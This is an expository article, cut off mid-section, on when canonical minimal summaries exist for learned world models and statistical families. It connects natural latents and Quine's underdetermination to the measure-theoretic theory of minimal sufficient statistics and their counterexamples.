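# Canonical minimal representations for learned world models: when they exist and how they are built

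## World models, latent variables and the search for a canonical summary

A world model is a learned probability distribution over observations, usually produced with the help of internal variables called latent variables, or latents. A weather model, for instance, assigns probabilities to tomorrow's thermometer readings using pressures at points without barometers, and a language model does the same for the next word using the activity of its hidden units. Two learners can assign the same probabilities to the same observations and still use different latents, which raises the question of whether there is a smallest body of information that every adequate model must contain. A latent is canonical if stated conditions determine it uniquely, up to relabelling, without referring to any particular learner.

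Researchers use "world model" in several other ways. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses it only for an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require an internal map of the world's state that a simple function, such as a linear one, can read from the network's activity. They don't consider good prediction enough, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that table a model of the game. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition. The probabilistic definition is broader and includes the lookup table. It suits the present question because it assumes nothing about what a good predictor has inside.

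### Equal predictions, different insides

Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a coin. Alice believes the coin has a fixed bias $p$, its probability of landing heads. She knows nothing about $p$, so she spreads her belief evenly from 0 to 1. Bob, who doesn't believe the coin has a bias, pictures each flip as a draw from an urn that starts with one white ball and one black ball. White means heads and black means tails, and after each draw the ball goes back with a new one of the same colour.

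After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, Alice and Bob both give the next head a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so they assign the same probability to every sequence. For heads, heads, tails, Alice averages $p^2(1-p)$ over all biases $p$, Bob multiplies ½ by ⅔ by ¼, and both get 1/12. But Alice's latent variable is a real number fixed before the first flip, while Bob's is a pair of whole numbers that changes with every draw.

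In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider the general case of two agents with probabilistic models of the same observables. The agents make the same predictions but may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) that there are surely "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". Quine offered little argument for this claim; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he "simply announces" it.

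Quine also found it hard to state a substantive version of the underdetermination thesis. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory produces a text that contradicts the original but makes the same predictions, yet Quine allowed that the man in the street would say only the names had changed. He therefore narrowed the thesis to rival theories that no reinterpretation of their predicates can reconcile, and called its truth an open question. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved the narrower thesis, under various ways of making its terms precise, for every consistent theory that has axioms an algorithm can list and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities.

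That result concerns theories in first-order logic and does not apply directly to probability distributions, but Quine's distinction does. If Alice stored the probability of tails instead of heads, she would only be relabelling her latent. The difference between her model and Bob's is harder to classify. In an endless run of flips, the fraction of white balls in Bob's urn converges to a limit, which has the same uniform distribution that Alice gives to her bias. Bob could therefore define "bias" as that limit and translate everything she says. After any finite number of flips he cannot, because the contents of his urn still leave the bias uncertain.

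Wentworth and Lorell call all this "indeterminacy", but Quine's readers reserve that word for something slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes the underdetermination of theories by observation from the indeterminacy of reference, where a translator may render one sentence as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". A proxy function swaps every object for another and adjusts the predicates to compensate, so the sentence as a whole keeps its import.

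In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study linear neural networks with two layers of weights. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the hidden activity but not the output. They could therefore choose a solution that solves the task perfectly while its hidden representations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant. When they also required the smallest total weight norm, only rotations and reflections of the hidden activity remained free.

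Ordinary training also produces such differences. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined thirty recurrent networks that track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All thirty were 100% accurate. In each, the researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units such that overwriting them with their activity on a different input made the output follow that input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These counts support only a limited conclusion, because every network contained the odd-or-even variable and only the number of units carrying it varied. Perhaps networks typically share content in this way but differ in how their units carry it. A canonical latent would be shared content of this kind, with a proof that it had to be present.

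Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to want a canonical summary. People care about things like friends and trees, which are latent variables in human world models rather than sensor readings. An AI might match human predictions about text or images but organise them around quite different variables. If a human concept were canonical for observations that both sides predict equally well, any adequate model of those observations would contain it, so a researcher could expect to find it inside the AI's model. Some alignment proposals assume this, and Wentworth and Lorell offer their natural latents as variables for which the assumption holds. They also point to signs that concepts converge in practice: babies learn words from a handful of examples, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. These signs make convergence between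 humans and AIs plausible but do not guarantee it. Quine wavered over whether a rival theory with the same predictions should also count as true, and thought little depended on the answer, but such rivals matter to someone trying to read an AI's model, because the model may not contain the human concepts they are looking for.

### The vocabulary, with a coin

An *observable* is a random variable that the learner sees, such as the result of the third flip. A *latent*, such as Alice's bias, is an unobserved variable in a model, defined by its joint distribution with the observables. A *statistic* is a function of the data, such as the number of heads. A *family of distributions* is a set of candidate distributions for the same data. The coin's family contains one distribution over sequences of flips for each value of $p$.

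Two different statistics can hold the same information. For example, if the number of coin flips is known, the number of heads determines the number of tails, and vice versa. Probabilists represent this shared information by a *sub-σ-field*, a collection of events closed under complements and countable unions. It can be thought of as the list of yes-or-no questions that the information settles. Two flips have four possible outcomes and hence sixteen events. Knowing only the number of heads settles eight of them, namely those assembled from "no heads", "one head" and "two heads". It doesn't settle whether the first flip was heads. Knowing the number of tails settles the same eight events, so both statistics generate the same sub-σ-field.

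A *null event* is an event with probability zero. A fair coin landing heads forever is a null event, even though it is logically possible. Two statistics that differ only on a null event count as the same. For a family of distributions, the event must be null under every member, so "heads forever" doesn't qualify if the family includes a coin with heads on both sides.

Three quantities measure information. *Entropy* is average uncertainty in bits,

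$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

and comes to 1 bit for a flip of a fair coin and about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. It is zero exactly when $X$ determines $Y$, as a full record of the flips determines the number of heads.

*Mutual information* is the uncertainty that one variable removes about another,

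$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Under Alice's model, two flips agree with probability ⅔, so seeing the first lowers her uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to 0.918 bits. The mutual information between the flips is therefore 0.082 bits. It falls to zero once she knows the bias, because the flips are then independent.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly a distribution $Q$ stands in for the true one $P$:

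$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Treating the nine-in-ten coin as fair gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per flip. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, as Alice's and Bob's are for any number of flips.

### Three meanings of "minimal summary"

Statisticians usually want to summarise data about an unknown parameter. A statistic is sufficient for this when the conditional distribution of the data, given the statistic, is the same for every value of the parameter. If three flips of a coin gave two heads, the orders HHT, HTH and THH each have probability ⅓ whatever the coin's bias, so the order gives no further information about the bias and the number of heads is sufficient. Separate counts of heads for the first and second halves of a series of flips are also sufficient, but they keep more detail than necessary, since their sum is enough.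 The online notebook entry *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic necessary if it can be computed from every sufficient statistic, and minimal sufficient if it is both necessary and sufficient.

Summarising the past to predict the future is a different task from summarising data to estimate a parameter, although the same notebook entry treats both under one heading. Suppose a coin is known to repeat its previous face nine times in ten. No parameter is unknown, so a summary of the data about the parameter can be empty. A forecaster still needs to remember the last flip, but nothing else. With an ordinary coin of known bias, the flips are independent, so the forecaster doesn't need to remember any of them.

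The remaining meaning concerns what two parts of the world have in common, without treating either part as the past or as evidence. For example, two cameras film three flips of a fair coin. One records the first and second flips, and the other records the second and third. The recordings share the second flip. Either recording shows it, and once it is known, the two recordings are independent. Wentworth and Lorell use this meaning.

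All of these summaries retain information about something specified in advance and can drop the rest. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that a latent state may support accurate forecasts of every future observation and still lose a distinction that affects reward or the choice of action. Suppose the year stamped on a coin is visible before the first flip and sets the payoff, but has no effect on how the coin lands. The smallest summary for forecasting flips omits the year. Similarly, a minimal summary can omit things people care about if they make no difference to the observations it is meant to predict.

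### Existence, uniqueness and computation

An adequate summary always exists, because the data can serve as their own summary, but a smallest one may not. Consider two successive flips of the sticky coin. A latent accounts for their dependence if the flips are independent once it is known, and the smallest such latent is one that every other such latent determines. The first flip accounts for the dependence, because once it is known it can no longer vary with the second. The second flip does too, for the same reason. The smallest latent would therefore have to be recoverable from either flip alone. But all four combinations of faces can occur, so the latent's value when the first flip is heads must also be its value for both faces of the second flip, and therefore its value when the first flip is tails. The latent is then constant and cannot account for the dependence, so no smallest latent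 exists. Yet the forecaster's problem for the same two flips does have a smallest summary, the first flip. Whether a minimal summary exists can therefore depend on which meaning of the term is used.

Whether the smallest summary is unique depends on how sizes are compared. If "smallest" means computable from every adequate summary, then any two smallest summaries can be computed from each other, and they differ only in their labels (and on null events). If it means fewest bits or fewest parts, this reasoning fails because two summaries of equal size can hold different information. For example, the first and second flips of the sticky coin each carry one bit, but neither determines the other. The circuit sizes that He and colleagues report count parts, so they do not identify a canonical latent, meaning one that can be computed from every other adequate summary.

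Computing a minimal summary is a further problem, because the definition compares it with every alternative but gives no method for finding it. Even searching for the smallest working set of components soon takes a lot of computation. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words), He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the fourteen most influential heads. The full set has $2^{144}$ subsets, and across all 144 heads they report results only for single heads and pairs. Storing a summary can also be a problem, even when computing it is easy. Predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias only requires counting heads and tails, but the counts grow without limit, so a machine with fixed memory will eventually have to round them.

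## Minimal sufficient statistics in dominated families

The theory of minimal summaries is most complete for data used to infer an unknown parameter. R. A. Fisher introduced sufficient statistics for this case in 1922. Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage reformulated the subject in terms of abstract measure theory in 1949, and Bahadur continued their work in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (1954). Their main results concern dominated families, in which every distribution has a density with respect to one σ-finite measure. A measure is σ-finite if the space splits into countably many pieces of finite size. Length on the real line and the number of points in a subset of a countable set are both σ-finite measures, so most families in ordinary statistical use are dominated. Every dominated family has a minimal sufficient sub-σ-field, but an undominated family may have none.

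### Definitions and the factorization theorem

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of possible data, $\Sigma$ its σ-field of events, and $\{P_\theta\}$ the family, with one distribution for each value of the parameter $\theta$. For a sub-σ-field $\mathcal A$, the conditional probability $P_\theta(B\mid\mathcal A)$ is the probability of $B$ for someone who knows which events in $\mathcal A$ have happened. The lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) call $\mathcal A$ sufficient if every event $B$ has a function $\kappa_B$, computable from the information in $\mathcal A$, such that

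$$P_\theta(B\mid\mathcal A)=\kappa_B\quad P_\theta\text{-almost surely, for every }\theta.$$

"Almost surely" allows exceptions on an event of probability zero. The function $\kappa_B$ does not depend on $\theta$, so this definition extends the earlier one, for sufficient statistics, to any sub-σ-field. A statistic $T$ is sufficient if $\sigma(T)$, the sub-σ-field it generates, is sufficient.

A sub-σ-field is minimal sufficient if it is sufficient and every other sufficient sub-σ-field contains it, up to null events of the family. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) instead defines a sufficient statistic $T$ as minimal if, for every sufficient statistic $S$, there is a measurable function $f$ with $T=f(S)$ almost surely under every $\theta$. In badly behaved spaces, a statistic $T$ can be minimal sufficient while the sub-σ-field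 $\sigma(T)$ it generates is not, or the other way round. If the values of $T$ are real numbers, vectors or sequences of real numbers, then $T$ is minimal whenever $\sigma(T)$ is.

Nobody wants to check sufficiency by computing conditional probabilities for every event. The factorization theorem provides a shortcut. If a dominated family has densities $f_\theta$, then $T$ is sufficient exactly when

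$$f_\theta(x)=g_\theta(T(x))\,h(x)$$

for every $\theta$ and almost every $x$. The factor $g_\theta$ may depend on the parameter but uses the data only through $T$, and $h$ does not involve the parameter at all. Jerzy Neyman gave a first version in 1935, which Halmos, Savage and Bahadur extended to the general dominated case.

*Sufficiency and Estimation* includes an example with a non-trivial $h$. Suppose $n$ independent positive readings each have the gamma density $x^{\theta-1}e^{-x}/\Gamma(\theta)$. Their joint density is

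$$(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{\theta-1}\,e^{-(x_1+\dots+x_n)}\,/\,\Gamma(\theta)^n.$$

The factor of the density that contains $\theta$ depends on the readings only through their product, so the product is sufficient. The sum of the readings also affects the density, but it appears only in $h$, which cancels in the ratio of the densities at two values of $\theta$.

### Three flips of a coin

Factorization shows that a statistic is sufficient. To find a minimal sufficient statistic, Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, grouped data points by likelihood ratio, putting $x$ and $y$ in the same class if $f_\theta(y)=k\,f_\theta(x)$ for every $\theta$, where $k$ is a non-zero constant that does not depend on $\theta$. One of their examples was a series of coin flips.

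Three flips of a coin with unknown bias $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, have eight possible outcomes. Dividing the probability of one outcome by that of another gives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\text{difference in the number of heads}},$$

which is free of $p$ only if the two outcomes have equally many heads. The eight outcomes therefore fall into four classes. The last column of the table divides each probability by ⅛, the fair coin's probability for the same outcome, for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

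| Outcomes in the class | Heads | Probability of each outcome | Ratio to the fair coin at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | $(1-p)^3$ | 0.008 |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 1 | $p(1-p)^2$ | 0.072 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 2 | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.648 |
| HHH | 3 | $p^3$ | 5.832 |

The full σ-field for three flips contains $2^8=256$ events, and the four classes generate only $2^4=16$ of them. Merging any two classes would lose information about the bias. If a summary reported only "one or two heads", for instance, the conditional probability of two heads given that report would be

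$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2}=p,$$

which depends on the parameter, so the summary would not be sufficient. Splitting a class would only add detail about the order of the flips.

The same reasoning sorts the $2^n$ outcomes of $n$ flips into $n+1$ classes. Lehmann and Scheffé noticed that two different biases are enough to produce these classes. The likelihood ratio of two outcomes is $(p/(1-p))^d$, where $d$ is the difference in their number of heads, and it takes the same value at two biases only if $d$ is zero. It can therefore be enough to compare outcomes under a few members of the family instead of all of them, which becomes important when the data are continuous.

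### A countable subfamily with the same null events

The general existence proof needs a reference distribution, like the fair coin in the table. An event must have probability zero under the reference exactly when it has probability zero under every member of the family, so that every member has a density with respect to the reference. Halmos and Savage obtained such a distribution by proving that a dominated family contains a countable subfamily with the same null events as the whole family. Their lemma soon became popular in its own right and proved useful in many other contexts, according to Cassese's *The Theorem of Halmos and Savage Under Finite Additivity* (2014).

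A single member may dominate the whole family, as the fair coin does for three flips. Now suppose a reading is uniformly distributed on an interval of length one centred at an unknown $\theta$. No single member dominates this family, because each gives probability zero to everything outside its own interval. The members centred at whole numbers together dominate it, since their intervals cover the line. They are not enough for two independent readings. The readings 0.4 and 0.6 fall in different intervals, but a distribution centred at 0.5 can produce both. The members with rational centres are enough for two readings, and there are only countably many of them.

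The proof in *Sufficiency and Estimation* first rescales the dominating measure $\mu$ on each of its finite pieces to get a probability measure with the same null events. This measure may be positive on a region to which every member of the family gives probability zero. Removing the largest such region and rescaling again gives a probability measure $\mu_0$ whose null events are exactly those of the family. Since $\mu_0$ need not be a mixture of members, the proof needs another step.

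For any countable subfamily, let $\gamma$ be the largest $\mu_0$-measure of an event that is null under all its members. Adding members can only reduce $\gamma$. Some sequence of countable subfamilies has values of $\gamma$ that approach the infimum, $\alpha$, and the union of these subfamilies is countable and attains $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were positive, there would be an event $C$ with $\mu_0(C)=\alpha$ that is null under the whole union. But $C$ is not null under $\mu_0$, so some member $P$ of the original family gives it positive probability. Adding $P$ would then reduce $\gamma$ below $\alpha$, because the part of $C$ where $P$ has positive density would no longer contribute to $\gamma$. This contradicts the choice of $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is zero. Any event that is null under the countable union is therefore null under $\mu_0$, and hence under every member of the family.

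### Densities against a mixture

Call the members of this subfamily $Q_1,Q_2,\dots$ and combine them into one distribution,

$$\nu=\tfrac12Q_1+\tfrac14Q_2+\tfrac18Q_3+\cdots.$$

Any positive weights that add up to one would work. The mixture $\nu$ gives an event probability zero exactly when every $Q_k$ does, so its null events are those of the whole family. Each $P_\theta$ therefore has a density $r_\theta=dP_\theta/d\nu$. Let $\mathcal A$ be the sub-σ-field generated by these densities, which is the smallest one containing every event $\{r_\theta>t\}$.

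The factorization theorem shows at once that $\mathcal A$ is sufficient, with $g_\theta=r_\theta$ and $h=1$. To prove that it is minimal, take any other sufficient sub-σ-field $\mathcal C$. For each event $B$, all the $Q_k$ share one conditional probability $\kappa_B$ given $\mathcal C$, and so their mixture $\nu$ has it too. This means that

$$P_\theta(B)=\int\kappa_B\,dP_\theta=\int\kappa_B\,r_\theta\,d\nu=\int_B E_\nu[r_\theta\mid\mathcal C]\,d\nu,$$

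where $E_\nu[r_\theta\mid\mathcal C]$ is the average of $r_\theta$ under $\nu$ given the information in $\mathcal C$. The last step uses the fact that $\kappa_B$ is itself the conditional average of the indicator of $B$, and that an expected product doesn't change when the conditional averaging moves from one factor to the other.

By the definition of a density, $P_\theta(B)$ is also the integral of $r_\theta$ over $B$. The two integrals agree for every $B$, so $r_\theta$ equals its conditional average given $\mathcal C$, except on a null event. Every event "$r_\theta$ is greater than $t$" therefore differs from some event in $\mathcal C$ only by a null event. Complements and countable unions preserve this property, so it extends to all of $\mathcal A$. Since $\mathcal C$ was an arbitrary sufficient sub-σ-field, $\mathcal A$ is minimal.

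*Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003), from the same lecture course, credits this theorem to Bahadur and adds that only one minimal sufficient sub-σ-field contains all the family's null events. A dominated family therefore has a canonical minimal sufficient sub-σ-field.

The proof depends on the choice of $\nu$. In *On the Existence of a Minimal Sufficient Subfield*, Hasegawa and Perlman (1973) examined an earlier construction by T. S. Pitcher that took members two at a time and used the density of each with respect to their sum. They applied it to the uniform distributions over [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. The sum of the first two gives [2, 3] measure zero, so the densities with respect to that sum can take any values there. If they increase linearly across the interval, they distinguish all its points. With the same choice for the other pairs, the construction returns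 the full σ-field on [0, 3], although knowing which interval contains the observation is sufficient. With respect to an equal mixture of all three members, each density must be 3 on its own interval and 0 on the others, apart from null events, so this problem does not arise.

### From a sub-σ-field to a statistic

The existence proof gives a sub-σ-field, but a learner needs a function it can compute. The obvious candidate maps a data point $x$ to the densities $r_\theta(x)$ for all $\theta$, but each density is determined only up to a null event that can depend on $\theta$. With uncountably many parameter values, these null events can together cover the entire sample space.

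Lehmann and Scheffé dealt with this by adding a condition, separability. The densities form a separable family if some countable subset of them comes arbitrarily close to every member, where the distance between densities $f$ and $g$ is $\int|f-g|\,d\mu$. This always holds if the data are points in a Euclidean space with its usual events. Let $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ index such a countable subset, and use the corresponding members in the mixture $\nu$. The statistic

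$$S(x)=(r_{\theta_1}(x),\,r_{\theta_2}(x),\,\dots)$$

is then minimal sufficient. For readings that are uniform on an interval of length one around $\theta$, the rational centres suffice. The likelihood is 1 when $\theta$ lies above the largest reading minus ½ and below the smallest reading plus ½, and 0 otherwise. The list of densities therefore determines the smallest and largest readings and nothing more, and these two numbers form a minimal sufficient statistic.

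The separability condition requires more than the lemma of Halmos and Savage provides. The fair coin alone has the same null events as all coins with bias strictly between 0 and 1, but its density against itself is 1 for every outcome, so that density carries no information about the bias. A dominated family can also fail to be separable. One example has a coin for every real number, all fair except one that lands heads with probability 0.9, and the parameter identifies the loaded coin. The distribution under which all coins are fair dominates the family. But for any two members there is an event, such as "heads on the first loaded coin and tails on the second", whose probabilities under them differ by 0.4, so no countable subset can approximate them all. A minimal sufficient sub-σ-field still exists here, although Lehmann and Scheffé's construction of a statistic doesn't apply.

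Bahadur's *Statistics and Subfields* (1955) settled how statistics relate to sub-σ-fields on Euclidean sample spaces. Every sub-σ-field is equivalent, up to null events, to one generated by a single real-valued random variable. In the dominated case, a minimal sufficient statistic also generates a minimal sufficient sub-σ-field. A measurable function can therefore encode the smallest and largest readings in one real number without losing either, so counting a summary's coordinates is informative only with some further requirement, such as continuity. The theorem has to allow for null events, because if equality had to be exact, every sub-σ-field would come from a statistic only when the sample space is countable and all its subsets are events.

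### Why the textbook criterion is false

Textbooks usually present Lehmann and Scheffé's construction as a short test, which Cavalcante and Patriota show is false in general. Under this test, a statistic $T$ is minimal sufficient if $T(x)=T(y)$ holds exactly when $f_\theta(y)=k\,f_\theta(x)$ for every $\theta$ and some positive constant $k$ that does not depend on $\theta$. Cavalcante and Patriota found the test in this form in books by Schervish, by Wasserman, and by Mavrakakis and Penzer.

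Their counterexample uses independent readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1. With two readings, the data form a point in the plane, and the sum of the readings is sufficient. Let $g$ be a function from the real line onto the plane, such as a space-filling curve. For each $\theta$, the construction changes the density to zero at the single point $g(\theta)$. A point has no area, so the altered function is still a density of the same normal distribution, and the statistical model is unchanged.

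For any two different points $x$ and $y$, there is now a $\theta$ with $g(\theta)=y$, because $g$ reaches every point. For that $\theta$, the density is zero at $y$ and positive at $x$, so no positive constant can relate the two densities. Every point is therefore its own class, and by the criterion the full pair of readings is minimal sufficient. If that were true, one could almost surely compute both readings from their sum. But a rule for doing so can be right for at most one point on each line $x_1+x_2=c$, and a measurable set that meets each of these parallel lines at most once has zero area.

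The usual proof goes wrong by applying the factorization theorem at every point, when the theorem holds only almost everywhere. Each $\theta$ has one exceptional point, and together these points fill the plane. The minimal sufficient sub-σ-field avoids this problem. Each event in it depends on at most countably many of the generating densities, so altering each density at its exceptional point changes the event by at most countably many points, which form a null event. Only the partition of the plane into individual points depends on the choice of densities. The problem also doesn't arise for three coin flips, because every outcome has positive probability and its density is therefore uniquely determined.

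In 1950, Lehmann and Scheffé warned that "a pathological choice" of densities could make the construction fail when there are uncountably many parameter values, so they applied it only to a countable subfamily that approximates the rest of the family. Their theorem is correct, but the textbook version fails because it omits this restriction.

Cavalcante and Patriota also refute a separate criterion, due to Johann Pfanzagl, with an example in which null events play no part. Pfanzagl's criterion starts from a factorization $f_\theta=g_\theta(T)\,h$. If the factors $g_\theta$, for some countable set of parameter values, distinguish every two values of $T$, the criterion calls $T$ minimal sufficient. Consider four outcomes with probabilities

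$$\frac{\theta}{3},\quad\frac{2\theta}{3},\quad\frac{1-\theta}{3},\quad\frac{2(1-\theta)}{3},$$

where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. It is sufficient to know whether the outcome is one of the first two, since within that pair the second outcome always has probability ⅔, and the same holds for the fourth outcome within the other pair. But the probabilities themselves also give a valid factorization for the statistic that reports the exact outcome, with $h=1$. As functions of $\theta$ they are all different, even over the rational values alone, so the criterion calls the exact outcome minimal sufficient. It can't be, because nobody can recover it from the pair.

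Testing the factors for equality is a mistake because only their proportions matter. The second outcome is always twice as likely as the first, so knowing which of the two occurred gives no information about $\theta$. The textbook criterion and the existence proof both handle this case correctly. In the proof, $\nu$ is a mixture of members, so it also makes the second outcome twice as likely, and the factor of two cancels in the densities against $\nu$. A reference distribution that only has the right null events would not be enough. The uniform distribution on the four outcomes has them, but the densities against it are $4\theta/3$ at the first outcome and $8\theta/3$ at the second.

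### Comparing likelihoods over a countable subfamily

Cavalcante and Patriota's repair starts with a statistic $T$ already known to be sufficient, usually from the factorization theorem. Suppose there is a countable set $\Theta_0$ of parameter values such that $T(x)=T(y)$ whenever the likelihoods of $x$ and $y$ are proportional across $\Theta_0$. Then $T$ is minimal sufficient. They prove this for a class of sample spaces that includes every Euclidean space. The result holds because a countable union of null events is null, so any two choices of the densities for $\Theta_0$ agree outside a single null event.

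For two normal readings, the means 0 and 1 are enough. The ratio of the two unaltered densities is $e^{x_1+x_2-1}$, so two unaltered points whose likelihoods are proportional at both means have the same sum. The alteration affects only the points $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, and neither now has a likelihood proportional to that of any other point. The sum therefore still passes the test for minimal sufficiency, as it should, when the densities are altered. The full pair of readings fails the test for every countable $\Theta_0$, because there are always distinct unaltered points with the same sum and proportional likelihoods. In the four-outcome example, any two values of $\theta$ are enough to show that the statistic reporting the pair is minimal. The exact outcome fails the test because the first two outcomes have proportional likelihoods.

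One has to establish sufficiency separately because $\Theta_0$ may be too small to guarantee it. If $\Theta_0$ contains a single parameter value, all points with positive density count as proportional, and a constant statistic can satisfy the comparison without carrying any information. The comparison must also hold at every point, including points where all the densities vanish. Any two such points count as proportional, so an otherwise valid $T$ that takes different values at them fails the comparison. In that case, one can redefine $T$ on that null event, apply the method to the new version, and carry the conclusion back to the original.

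The method also applies to families too large for a finite list of parameters. Suppose $n$ readings come from an unknown density about which one knows only that it is symmetric around zero. The absolute values of the readings, in increasing order, are sufficient. To prove them minimal, Cavalcante and Patriota compare likelihoods only for Cauchy densities centred at zero with rational scales $\alpha$. If the data sets $x$ and $y$ have proportional likelihoods at all those scales, the polynomials

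$$\prod_{k=1}^n(\alpha^2+x_k^2)\quad\text{and}\quad\prod_{k=1}^n(\alpha^2+y_k^2)$$

are proportional too, and so have the same roots, $\pm i x_k$ and $\pm i y_k$. The absolute values must then agree. A countable set of Cauchy distributions thus settles the question for every symmetric density.

The textbook criterion is valid under a condition that M. Sato published in 1996 for Euclidean spaces and that Cavalcante and Patriota extend to more general spaces. There must be a countable set of parameter values such that, for each $\theta$, the densities for some sequence from the set converge almost everywhere, and $f_\theta(x)$ equals the limit wherever it exists and zero elsewhere. The ordinary normal densities meet this condition because they vary continuously with the mean. The altered densities fail it because, for most $\theta$, the neighbouring densities approach a positive limit at $g(\theta)$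 while $f_\theta$ is zero there.

For exponential families there is a simpler test that makes no pointwise comparison at all. These are the families whose densities have the form

$$f_\theta(x)=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\eta_i(\theta)\,T_i(x)-B(\theta)\Big)\,h(x)$$

almost everywhere. If no linear combination of the functions $\eta_i$ is constant in $\theta$, apart from the one with all coefficients zero, then $(T_1,\dots,T_k)$ is minimal sufficient. For the coin, $k$ is 1, $T_1$ is the number of heads and $\eta_1$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which varies with $p$. The formula only has to hold almost everywhere, so the altered normal densities pass this test too.

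## Families that have no minimal sufficient statistic

An undominated family may have no minimal sufficient sub-σ-field, or minimal sufficient field for short. Hasegawa and Perlman credit the discovery to T. S. Pitcher's 1957 paper *Sets of measures not admitting necessary and sufficient statistics or subfields*. Undominated families are common in nonparametric statistics, where the unknown is a whole distribution rather than a few numbers. For example, the family of all distributions on the real line includes a point mass at every real number, which is a distribution that always produces that number. A dominating measure would have to give positive weight to each of these uncountably many points, which no σ-finite measure can do.

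Point masses and a non-Borel set are enough to prove that some families have no minimal sufficient statistic. The Borel sets are the sets we can build from intervals by taking complements and countable unions, and they are the usual events for a real-valued observation. There are only as many Borel sets as real numbers, but there are more sets of real numbers than real numbers, so non-Borel sets exist.

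### Merging pairs of points

Let $E$ be a non-Borel set of positive numbers. The data consist of one nonzero real number $x$, and the events are the Borel sets. Write $\delta_y$ for the point mass at $y$. For each $y$ in $E$, the family contains the fair mixture

$$m_y=\tfrac12\delta_y+\tfrac12\delta_{-y}.$$

For every positive $y$ outside $E$, the family contains $\delta_y$ and $\delta_{-y}$ as separate members. If $|x|$ lies in $E$, $x$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its sign gives no information about which member produced the data. The sign does identify the member when $|x|$ lies outside $E$. The ideal summary would therefore be $|x|$ in the first case and $x$ in the second, but no field corresponds to this summary.

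Every nonzero number has positive probability under some member, so the only null event is the empty set. Comparisons between fields normally hold only up to null events, but here they are exact.

Take a single $y$ in $E$, and let $\mathcal A_y$ consist of the Borel sets that contain both $y$ and $-y$ or neither. This field merges one pair of points and leaves everything else distinct. It is sufficient, because for any event $B$ the function

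$$\kappa_B(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(1_B(y)+1_B(-y)\big)&\text{if }x=\pm y,\\[2pt]1_B(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

is the conditional probability of $B$ under every member, where $1_B$ is 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere. This function differs from $1_B$ at two points at most, so it is still Borel.

Suppose that a minimal sufficient field $\mathcal M$ exists. It must lie inside $\mathcal A_y$ for every $y$ in $E$, so every $\mathcal M$-measurable function takes the same value at $y$ and $-y$ for all such $y$. Since $\mathcal M$ is sufficient, some $\mathcal M$-measurable function $\kappa$ gives the conditional probability of "$x$ is positive" under every member of the family.

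For a positive $y$ outside $E$, the member $\delta_y$ always produces a positive number, so $\kappa(y)=1$. For $y$ in $E$, the average of $\kappa$ under $m_y$ must equal the probability of a positive number, which is ½. The values $\kappa(y)$ and $\kappa(-y)$ are equal, so both are ½. Hence

$$E=\{x>0:\kappa(x)=\tfrac12\}.$$

But $\kappa$ is a Borel function, so the set on the right is Borel, and $E$ is not. No minimal sufficient field exists.

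The same argument also shows that no minimal sufficient statistic exists. For each $y$ in $E$, the statistic that maps $-y$ to $y$ and leaves every other data point unchanged is sufficient. A minimal statistic $T$ would be a function of each of these statistics, so $T(y)=T(-y)$ for every $y$ in $E$, which leads to the same contradiction.

Any countable number of mergers is allowed, because changing a Borel function at countably many points leaves it Borel. Uncountably many are also allowed if the numbers $y$ involved form a Borel set. The full collection is not allowed, because no Borel function merges exactly those pairs.

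### Every sufficient field has a smaller one inside it

Hasegawa and Perlman start from a 1961 theorem by D. L. Burkholder that makes the failure more precise. The intersection of finitely or countably many sufficient fields is sufficient, provided that each contains the family's null events. Without this condition, the intersection may not be sufficient, even for a coin flip. Suppose two clerks record the same flip of a coin with unknown bias, and their records disagree with probability zero whatever the bias. Either record is sufficient. But because a disagreement is logically possible, the only events that can be determined from either record alone are the certain event and the impossible one, which carry no information about the bias.

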